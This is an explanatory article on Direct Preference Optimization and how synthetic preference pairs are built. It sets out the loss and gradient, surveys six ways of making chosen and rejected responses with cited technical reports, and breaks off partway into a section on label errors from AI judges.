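# Synthetic preference pairs in DPO training and what they do to the preference signal

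## What DPO learns from a preference pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. DPO changes the model's weights so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned general language from a large body of text and has then learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning.

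Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, which requires the model to generate new text throughout training. DPO uses preference data more directly (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025) because it trains the language model itself on the pairs, without a reward model or newly generated text.

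In most of the 2023 DPO experiments, people supplied the labels. Today the pairs are often synthetic, meaning that a language model writes the responses, chooses the label, or does both. The DPO loss does not depend on where a pair came from. Any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses counts as a preference, so the usefulness of a synthetic pair depends on what that difference is.

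### Scores, probabilities and the reference model

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a description of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model supposes that every response to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward, and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people will pick one response over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

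Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If response A's reward is 1 point higher than response B's, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change them. The model also assumes that preferences fit a single ranking, which real preferences may not. For example, a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that pattern.

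Training on reward alone could lead a language model into strange text that happens to score well. RLHF guards against this with a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, and with a penalty for moving away from it. The aim is then to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence of the trained model from the reference model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is weighted against reward, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

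This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x. The best model takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving for the reward instead:

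r(x,y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels. The remaining term for each response, called the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

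### The loss and its gradient

Let y_w stand for the chosen response (the "winner"), y_l for the rejected one and π_θ for the trained model. The DPO loss on a single pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The expression inside σ is the scaled margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the scaled margin is the probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the pair's loss is the negative log of that probability. The loss for the dataset is the average over all pairs.

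With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, so the term ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) raises the probability of the chosen response and −∇log π_θ(y_l|x) lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) scales each pair's contribution. It equals the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards, so the step is larger for pairs the model misorders than for pairs it already orders correctly. The leading β scales the whole step. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the σ factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

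Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards for a pair are 0 and the scaled margin is 0. If, later in training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 15 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 15, the difference between the two changes is 30. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is then 3.

| Scaled margin | Modelled probability that chosen wins | Loss | Gradient weight |
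|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The weight falls more than tenfold as the margin goes from 0 to 3, so a pair that is easy to tell apart soon has little effect on training. A small change in the model can be enough to cause this. For a response of 300 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), a shift of 15 in log-probability is about 5% per token. A synthetic pair with an obvious giveaway can reach that point early, even if the giveaway has nothing to do with quality.

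In the row for −3, the model strongly favours the rejected response, and the pair's weight is nearly twice its starting value. The large weight is useful if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, the gradient pushes most strongly against a preference that was correct.

The DPO loss also depends only on how probable the two responses are relative to each other. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a model already minimises the loss if it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected response a probability of 0. The remaining 0.9 can go to responses that nobody compared.

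### What a whole dataset teaches

A single pair shows the direction of one step. To see where the steps lead, suppose that annotators compare responses A and B many times and sometimes disagree. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the optimum in that case:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] × [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)]^(1/β)

If annotators prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. At β = 1, DPO triples the probability of A relative to B. The odds are raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the factor becomes 3^10, or 59,049. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.03 to 0.1.

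Most datasets hold only one label for each comparison, so the recorded odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as long as the margin keeps growing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that overfitting in methods that rely on Bradley–Terry prompted Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant that aims at a fixed margin. With DPO, keeping the margin from growing too large depends in large part on the length of training and the learning rate.

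Pan and colleagues asked what DPO learns from the two groups of responses taken as wholes. Call the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt π_w and the distribution of rejected responses π_l. Their Theorem 4.3 states that, when the chosen and the rejected response are independent draws from these two distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

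Their proof takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of each response and shows that it is zero at this solution. The formula for two responses gives a shorter argument. With independent draws, A is chosen and B rejected with probability π_w(A)·π_l(B), and the reverse happens with probability π_w(B)·π_l(A). The odds in favour of A are therefore π_w(A)/π_l(A) divided by π_w(B)/π_l(B). Substituting these odds into the earlier formula for every pair of responses at once gives the theorem. Independence alone gives the data the Bradley–Terry form, with log(π_w/π_l) in place of the reward, whether or not people's preferences follow that model.

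DPO favors responses that the chosen source produces more often than the rejected source does. Quality affects the formula only to the extent that it makes the two sources differ. A response that both sources produce equally often keeps its probability under the reference model, up to rescaling. If the chosen source produces a response 10% more often than the rejected source does, DPO multiplies that response's probability by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by 24 at β = 0.03, again before rescaling. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, so the trained model becomes a copy of the chosen source. Pan and colleagues argue from this that the quality of chosen responses matters more than the quality of rejected ones, and they also test this claim experimentally.

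In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked the mathematics in a toy setting. They replaced the language model with a table of K possible answers, each with its own adjustable score. They picked a target distribution and drew the chosen answers from the reference distribution. They then worked out which distribution of rejected answers should lead DPO to the target, and drew the rejected answers from it. DPO converged on the target, and across several choices of target it came closer than four other training objectives did on the same data.

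Training a language model departs from these conditions in two ways. The first is that the chosen and rejected responses are often not drawn independently. They are independent if one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, but not if one model writes both and a judge picks the better, because whether a response is chosen then depends on its rival. Chen and colleagues study this second arrangement and note that, if the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the optimum can be the same whatever the source of the responses, but that this invariance is fragile and rests on a stringent assumption. In such data, the ratio π_w/π_l for a response equals its odds of beating a random rival from the same source. Under Bradley–Terry, those odds rank responses in the same order as their rewards do, so the theorem still predicts which responses gain on which, but no longer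 by how much.

DPO training does not reach an exact minimum, which would take an unlimited supply of pairs and a model able to set the probability of each response separately. Actual training runs can be very far from these conditions. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a DPO run on a model of 0.6 billion parameters with 89 pairs, β = 0.1 and 300 steps, which took four and a half minutes of computing time. The trained model still won 18 of 24 blind comparisons on held-out material, lost 2 and tied 4. Eighty-nine pairs are too few to determine a distribution over all possible responses, but they can change a habit, in this case a tendency to repetition, even on prompts that are not in the pairs.

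Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where each response can be adjusted independently, DPO gives no training signal to a response absent from the data, however good it is. In an actual network, responses share weights, so what the model learns from one pair carries over to other responses. Accidental regularities in the pairs carry over too.

### Prompt, responses and label

A developer can generate any of the three parts of a preference pair and leave the others to people.

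Generated prompts determine which tasks the model trains on. LLM-jp, a Japanese group that trains open models, wrote 2,243 mathematics problems by hand for the supervised stage of LLM-jp-4 and used the model gpt-oss-120b to write variations on each. About 150,000 problems remained after filtering, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The same technique can supply prompts for preference pairs. A poor set of prompts leaves gaps in what the pairs cover, but it cannot by itself cause the worse response to be labelled as chosen.

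Generated responses determine how the chosen and rejected sides of a pair can differ, and generated labels determine which response goes on which side. The responses were synthetic from the beginning, since people in RLHF already compared text written by a model. Generated labels are also older than the current wave of synthetic data suggests. In one of their 2023 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had a language model continue the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier, rather than a person, to mark the more positive continuation as chosen. They used the classifier because it gave them a known true reward against which to measure DPO. Outside such a test, the true reward is unknown and the label is an estimate of it.

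Today that estimate usually comes from an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the whole process of building pairs. Its developers reused prompts from supervised fine-tuning, sampled four responses per prompt from their own model, had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them, and ranked them on a composite of those scores, language and length. From 60,850 prompts, they kept 12,204 pairs for the smaller of their two models and 14,679 for the larger.

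They collected no human labels because they lacked the resources. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain choice between two responses took annotators 419 seconds, while the time and money spent on model calls were negligible by comparison. The prompts were deliberately hard and the responses long, so other tasks would go faster. At 419 seconds per pair, though, the 12,204 pairs for the smaller Cantonese model would have taken people about 1,420 hours to label. DPO had made training cheap, but human labels were still expensive. A judge can also label a new batch as soon as the model changes, which matters to developers who want pairs from the latest version of their own model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives cost and scale as its reasons for using a judge, and adds that the goal is not to replace human judgement fully.

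Early evidence also suggested that a model's judgments might substitute for people's. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate summaries and compared its choices with those of people. In the closest match-up they tested, two people agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its prompt. But with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

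### The preference signal and how it fails

The preference signal is the part of the difference between chosen and rejected responses that reflects what the intended users prefer, whether users in general or one particular user. Any other difference between the responses affects π_w/π_l in the same way.

The preference signal can fail because the chosen and rejected responses are in the wrong order. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied four widely used open datasets, which include both human and GPT-4 annotations, and found that an independent reward model ranked only 70 to 80% of pairs in the marked order, although some of the disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes. The responses can also differ in a shortcut feature, such as length or the house style of a particular model. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) observes that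 the methods for producing preference data at scale do not control what separates the two responses. The gap between them can also be too small, since DPO learns nothing where π_w and π_l, the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, coincide. Finally, the trained model might hardly ever produce responses like those in the pairs, so much of the training goes into ranking text that will not appear in use.

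Human-labelled pairs can have the same faults. People misjudge pairs, are swayed by length, and compare answers that are nearly identical or come from a model other than the one being trained. But scattered mistakes by many annotators partly cancel and mostly weaken the signal. A single judge or writing model repeats the same bias from pair to pair, and DPO treats that bias as a preference.

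## How synthetic chosen and rejected responses are made

Developers make synthetic pairs in six main ways, each of which needs a substitute for a person's choice between two responses. The substitute may be a score, the size of the model that wrote the response, an instruction that the developer later deletes, or a test that the response passes or fails. The resulting label is right only if certain assumptions hold, and these vary by method.

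A single dataset often combines pairs made in different ways. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, describes over 100,000 pairs from three kinds of source. For writing tasks, the developers sampled responses from their own model and scored them with a reward model trained in-house. For instructions with constraints, such as a length limit, people built and labelled the pairs by hand. For safety, the developers used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) to get the model to write refusals, which became the chosen responses.

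### High and low scores among the model's own samples

In the first method, the model being trained writes both responses. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, scores each with a reward model or an AI judge, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The chosen and rejected labels are correct if the intended users would rank the two answers the same way. The answers can be hard to rank because samples from one model tend to be similar.

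Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, gave an early version of this method. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and scored them with a reward model of 6.9 billion parameters. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, with rewards r_1 and r_2, they computed

σ((r_1 − r_2) / τ)

and kept the pair if the result exceeded a threshold η. With τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first response wins, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs whose rewards differ by more than 1.39. A larger τ demands a larger difference.

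Khaki and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on two preference datasets. Pairing the best of the 16 responses with the worst gave better results than using the same number of the datasets' original pairs. On one dataset this held even when the reward model had learned only from that dataset's own labels, so the improvement did not depend on new information about what people prefer. They attribute the improvement to the fact that the sampled responses came from the model in training, while the original ones did not. Pairing the best response with a random one worked poorly and, on one of the two benchmarks, did not improve on the starting model. The random response is sometimes good, and DPO then trains the model away from it. Keeping every pair above the threshold worked best, although it also produced more training pairs than the other rules. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so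 the comparison measures agreement with an AI judge and only indirectly with people.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this method. LLM-jp, the Japanese group whose generated mathematics problems appeared in the previous section, sampled four responses per prompt from each of its two fine-tuned models and built a separate dataset for each model. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. LLM-jp builds training data only with models under open-source licences that suit its own release terms, which excludes OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude and Llama. Because gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the answers used to fine-tune the two models, it was judging responses that partly imitated its own.

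The judge scored most responses for helpfulness and a smaller set for safety. LLM-jp took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and kept the pair only if it met these conditions:

| Data | Judge's scale | Highest score | Difference between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 to 10 | above 6 | at least 2 |
| Safety | 1 to 5 | above 3 | at least 1 |

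The condition on the highest score prevents the best of four bad answers from becoming a chosen response. The condition on the difference removes pairs with nearly equal scores. The difference condition is weaker for safety data, where a response scoring 4 can be paired with one scoring 3, so a one-point error by the judge can turn two equally safe responses into a preference pair.

LLM-jp also excluded pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. After all the filters, 154,561 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

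The number of pairs varied with the model's reasoning effort. For the smaller model, one set of mathematics prompts yielded 5,000 pairs at low effort and only 874 at high effort. More reasoning probably made the four answers to each prompt more alike, and when all four are correct, there is little difference between them to build a pair from.

LLM-jp trained with β = 0.5, well above the usual range. At this setting, 3-to-1 odds in favour of a response multiply its relative probability by only 9, far less than at β = 0.1. A bias in the judge's scores would also have less effect.

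*CantoneseLLM v2* used the same construction but reversed the rule on length, requiring the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. Its developers wanted to correct a fault from supervised fine-tuning, after which the smaller model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. DPO largely fixed this, and the model's benchmark average rose from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. But the benchmark's instructions were to answer with only the letter of the correct option, and the share of answers that did so fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38 because 29 of its 84 responses no longer began with a letter. The developers traced this to their selection rule, which ignored whether a response followed instructions and favoured longer answers however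 accurate the judge's scores were.

### Responses from many models, ranked by a judge

A developer can also collect responses from several models and have an AI judge rank them. The 2023 dataset UltraFeedback made this method popular. It contains just over 60,000 prompts, each with four responses from open and proprietary models of various sizes, and GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. The labels are right if the judge can compare responses on their merits despite the models' differences in length, layout and tone.

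*Tulu 3* (2024) adapted the method for a family of open models. Its developers collected prompts, including some from supervised fine-tuning and some new to the model. For each prompt, they randomly picked four models from a pool to write responses. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the developers averaged the ratings. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one.

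Averaging scores across criteria hides why one response was preferred. Suppose two responses are scored on honesty and three other criteria. The first gets 3 on honesty and 5 on the rest, and the second gets 5 on honesty and 4 on the rest. The averages are 4.5 and 4.25, so the less honest response becomes the chosen one. The resulting DPO pair doesn't show that the chosen response scored lower on honesty.

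The rule for rejected responses resembles the best-against-random rule that performed badly in Khaki and colleagues' experiments, but their 16 responses all came from one model. In a pool that mixes strong and weak models, a randomly picked rejected response is more likely to be clearly worse than the chosen one.

The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had 271,409 pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the GPT-4o ratings at about $10,000, or just under four cents per pair.

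A cheaper judge than GPT-4o might have done nearly as well. The Tülu 3 developers had five models label responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. These averages include many tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they would not show a bias that all five judges share.

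The developers also tried forming more pairs from UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt. This increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, but average performance stayed about the same, while adding new prompts improved performance. RS-DPO, by contrast, gained from using many pairs per prompt, although it drew them from 16 responses generated by the model in training.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of existing models, describes a recent variant in which several open-weight models answer each prompt. A judge compares the answers in pairs, using a reference answer and subject-specific criteria, and the answer that wins the most comparisons becomes the chosen response. The developers exclude models from the judge's family so that the judge doesn't favour its own style. If the answer from the model in training ranks third or lower, it becomes the rejected response.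 Otherwise, the second-best answer does. A second-best answer can be very good, so some pairs teach a small distinction between two acceptable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) instead describes a pool that always includes weak models, with the worst response as the rejected one.

Because the responses do not depend on the model being trained, other developers can reuse the data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on Hebrew language models, started with the pairs made for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and added a few thousand of its own. Reuse avoids generating and judging new responses, but the responses become outdated. The Tülu 3 developers found that their new mix improved on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for their 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect that the older models used to make UltraFeedback were mostly less capable than their larger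 model.

### The stronger model's response, without a judge

In the third method, a stronger model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one. This assigns the labels before either model writes a response, so the method needs no judge. A label is correct whenever the stronger model gives the better answer to that prompt.

Geng and colleagues used this method to simplify the Tülu 3 recipe. They kept its prompts but took the chosen responses from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected responses from the version with 1.5 billion. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation, and they no longer needed GPT-4o ratings. They call model size a noisy guide to quality, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Still, the model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks.

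The gap between the two models can be much wider. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) describes pairs for training language tutors in African languages, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen responses and small Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models wrote the rejected ones. This method provides a contrast that would be hard to get from people in languages with few trained annotators, but it also puts Gemini's phrasing in every chosen response.

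Pan and colleagues' theorem applies almost directly here because the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate sources. If the stronger model answers with a numbered list 60% of the time, the weaker one does so 20% of the time, and the two differ in no other way, then by the theorem DPO multiplies the odds of a list by 6^(1/β), even if a list is no better than a paragraph. That factor is 36 even at LLM-jp's β of 0.5.

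A judge can check whether the response assumed to be better actually is. *FinTrace* (2026), on models that use software tools to answer financial questions, first assumes that a reference solution is better than the trained model's own attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the two in random order, and the developers keep the pair only if the reference wins. This removes many wrong labels. However, every chosen solution still comes from the reference source and every rejected one from the trained model, so any difference in style between the two sources remains. The filter also discards pairs in which the model's attempt was better, although the model might have learned something from them if the labels had been reversed.

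### Rewriting a response to improve or spoil it

A developer can also start with one response and rewrite it to be better or worse, then label the better version as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels are correct only if the rewrite had the intended effect. The rewrite should also change little else, so that the model learns the intended preference from the pair.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, trained a model to improve its own answers. Their method, SynPO, starts with 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and an answer to each from GPT-4 Turbo. Each round then has four steps:

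1. The current model answers the 18,000 prompts.
2. A copy of the starting model learns to turn these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the response improver.
3. The current model answers a new set of about 50,000 generated prompts, and the improver rewrites its answers.
4. A small scoring model compares each rewrite with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. If the rewrite scores much higher, it becomes the chosen response and the starting model's answer becomes the rejected one.

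The starting model then trains on all the pairs collected so far. Dong and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and noted that DPO would also work. After the first round, the rejected response is an older answer from the starting model rather than the draft that the improver rewrote, so the difference between the chosen and rejected responses reflects both the latest edit and the progress of earlier rounds.

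Dong and colleagues compared SynPO with other sources of pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length:

| Source of pairs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Own samples, ranked by a scoring model, four rounds | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Own samples, judged by the model itself, four rounds | 26.1% | 24.8% |
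| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0% | 32.1% |

These gains are large for pairs made without human labels, but they depend partly on GPT-4 Turbo. The improver learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, so some of the gain may reflect a growing resemblance to that model. The ranking method in the second row had no GPT-4 Turbo answers to learn from. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, both SynPO models scored slightly lower after the fourth round than after the third.

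Developers can spoil a response more precisely by making it break a single requirement. For about 20,000 pairs, the Tülu 3 developers began with a prompt that contained several constraints and a response that met them. They had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to relax one constraint, then used a response to the easier prompt as the rejected response to the original. The rejected response may still be well written and relevant. These pairs clearly improved the model's scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, with little harm to its average score. Pairs built around personas for mathematics and code did not improve the skills they targeted.

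Other developers use a temporary instruction to create the contrast between responses. The Dicta-LM models tended to switch languages after reading a long web-search result in another language. The developers added an instruction about the language of the answer, sampled from the model, and then deleted the instruction from the pair. The two responses still differed in language, and the model had to learn to control its language without the instruction.

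The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using a system prompt in a similar way to get the model to write refusals of unsafe requests. It reports that training on human-written refusals, to which the model assigned very low probability, made it refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals avoided both problems. A refusal written by the model differs from the model's answer mainly in that it refuses, whereas a human-written one also differs in its whole manner of writing.

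A temporary instruction is less reliable when the aim is general quality. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports a direct test in which its developers sampled two responses under the plain prompt and two with an added instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive, which they assumed would produce better responses. For the smaller model, the judge preferred the plain response on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with the rest tied. Labelling by instruction alone would have put most of the decided pairs in the wrong order by the judge's standard. The developers used the scores instead. Anyone can check whether a response follows a deleted instruction about language or a word limit, but a more detailed response is only sometimes better.

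### The model's own implicit reward

After one round of DPO, a developer can use the model's own implicit reward to score any response, including one that wasn't in the training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called DICE based on this idea.

DICE samples several responses per prompt from the current model and computes the implicit reward of each. The response with the highest reward becomes the chosen one, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the process repeats. In each round, the reward compares the two most recent versions of the model, so it is higher for responses that the last round made more probable.

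No new information about people's preferences enters this loop. The label is right if the first round of DPO learned something general about good answers, and if this carries over to the model's new samples. Any bias from the first round carries over too. Chen and colleagues found that the chosen responses in their first generated dataset were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They therefore subtracted a penalty for length:

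score = implicit reward − α × length in characters

They searched for the α that brought the average difference in length closest to zero. The best value, α = 0.023, takes 23 points off a response for every additional 1,000 characters and gives an average difference of −21 characters. This balances length across the dataset, but individual pairs can still differ greatly. LLM-jp's ratio filter instead limits the difference in every pair.

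The second safeguard is to mix in pairs from the original preference dataset, so that the model does not rely entirely on its own scores. With both safeguards, DICE raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.02 percentage points for a model based on Zephyr and by 9.35 points for one based on Llama 3. The original data in these experiments was UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, although the paper describes it as human preference data. The preference signal was therefore synthetic from the start, and DICE extended it to new responses without calling a judge again.

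### A checkable outcome

For some tasks, a computer can check the response, for example by running a program's tests or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The developer uses a response that passes as chosen and one that fails as rejected, and any model can write either one. The label is right to the extent that the check measures what people want.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined such checks with responses from a stronger model. For programming, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, which the researchers verified by running the code, and each rejected response failed at least one test. They made 24,248 pairs this way, varying only the model that wrote the rejected responses, and trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on them.

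Using smaller models' failures as rejected responses gave better results than using the trained model's own failures, at every size and for both programming and mathematics. It also took only 0.9% to 50.1% of the estimated computation. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.1 points higher on programming and 1.9 points higher on mathematics when trained with a 3-billion-parameter model's failures instead of its own. The labels in every dataset compared passed the same check, so the difference must come from the content of the rejected responses.

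Cai and colleagues tested what in that content mattered by moving the failed programs to prompts they did not belong to. DPO on these mismatched pairs still outperformed DPO with the rejected text replaced by gibberish of the same length, by up to 1.28 points. A smaller advantage remained even after they shuffled the pieces of code within each program. Some of the benefit therefore came from the general character of the rejected code rather than from the error that made it fail.

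Checks can also expose mistakes in an AI judge's choices. The Tülu 3 developers made over 66,000 pairs for prompts with verifiable constraints and let GPT-4o pick the chosen responses. They then tested those responses with a small program for each kind of constraint. In about three pairs out of five, the chosen response broke an instruction, and removing these pairs left about 26,000. The labels on the removed pairs were not always reversed, because the rejected response may have broken the instruction too. The verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average score, and *Tulu 3* reports that the final mix used unverified pairs.

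Most requests have no such check, and where one exists, it covers only part of what a user might value. A check of the final answer fails a mathematics response with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line, but passes one that reaches the right number by a faulty argument. It also treats two correct solutions as equal even if only one is readable.

### One prompt, three pairs

An invented example shows how much the method of making a pair matters. The prompt is "In no more than 60 words, explain how to bleed a radiator." A good answer tells the reader to turn off the heating, let the radiator cool, open the valve with a key until the hissing stops and water appears, close the valve, and check the boiler pressure.

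One way to make a pair is to sample several answers from the model being trained, then use the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For example, the model writes four answers of 45 to 60 words. The best scores 8 and includes every step, while the worst scores 5 and doesn't say when to close a valve. They have the same tone and nearly the same length, so they differ mainly in the missing step. DPO then trains the model to avoid an omission it actually makes. If all four answers had included the step, the prompt might have produced no pair.

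One method takes the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a small one. For example, the large model might write a 58-word numbered list with every step, while the small model writes a 110-word paragraph that wrongly says to open the valve by turning it clockwise and ends with an offer of further help. The label is right, but the responses differ in accuracy, length, layout and manner, and DPO can widen the margin through any of them. If the large model uses lists throughout the dataset, layout will distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one in far more pairs than the valve mistake will. The model being trained may also never have made that mistake.

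A rejected response can be spoiled on purpose by generating it from a prompt with one constraint removed. Suppose a prompt sets a word limit and the chosen response is a correct answer of 58 words. A model removes the limit and answers the easier prompt in 140 words, which gives the rejected response. Both answers are accurate, and the longer one might be more useful to the reader, but the pair teaches the model to respect the limit. However, if the chosen response is shorter in every pair of this kind, the model can lower the loss just as well by always being brief, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Varying the constraint, so that some prompts set a minimum length, makes that less likely.

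All three labels are correct. The first pair corrects an omission, the second trains the model to write more like another model, and the third concerns a single instruction.

### The six constructions compared

| Construction | Cost | What must be true | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples, high score over low | Several samples and scores per prompt, repeated for each new model | The scorer ranks similar answers as the intended users would | The scorer's biases enter every pair, and prompts with uniform answers drop out |
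| Many models, ranked by a judge | Responses from large models plus judging, about $10,000 for Tülu 3's ratings, but reusable | The judge can compare quality across different styles | The model picks up the style of whichever models the judge favours |
| Stronger model over weaker | Two responses and no judging | The stronger model's answer is better on most prompts | Every habit that separates the two models looks like a preference |
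| Rewritten to improve or spoil | One additional response per pair, plus training an improver in SynPO | The rewrite had the intended effect and changed little else | Side effects of the rewrite, or a rewrite that did not change quality as planned |
| Ranked by implicit reward | Samples and their probabilities under two models, with no outside scorer | The first round of DPO learned preferences that hold for new responses | Errors and length bias from earlier rounds return in the new labels |
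| Checkable outcome | Cheap checks, but only for tasks that have them | Passing the check is what people want | Qualities outside the check receive no label, and faulty reasoning can pass |

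## Label errors from AI judges and reward models

Most of these methods use an AI judge or a reward model to choose between two responses, and both make mistakes. A pair has a label error when the people whose preferences it should reflect would prefer the response marked as worse. The harm depends on how many errors there are and, even more, on whether they have something in common.

### Random and systematic error

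Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that random mistakes flip 20% of the labels. A is marked as chosen if a person prefers it and the label survives (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if a person prefers B and the label flips (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The dataset therefore records a win for A 68% of the time. In general, if p is the true rate and ε is the share of flipped labels,

recorded rate = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

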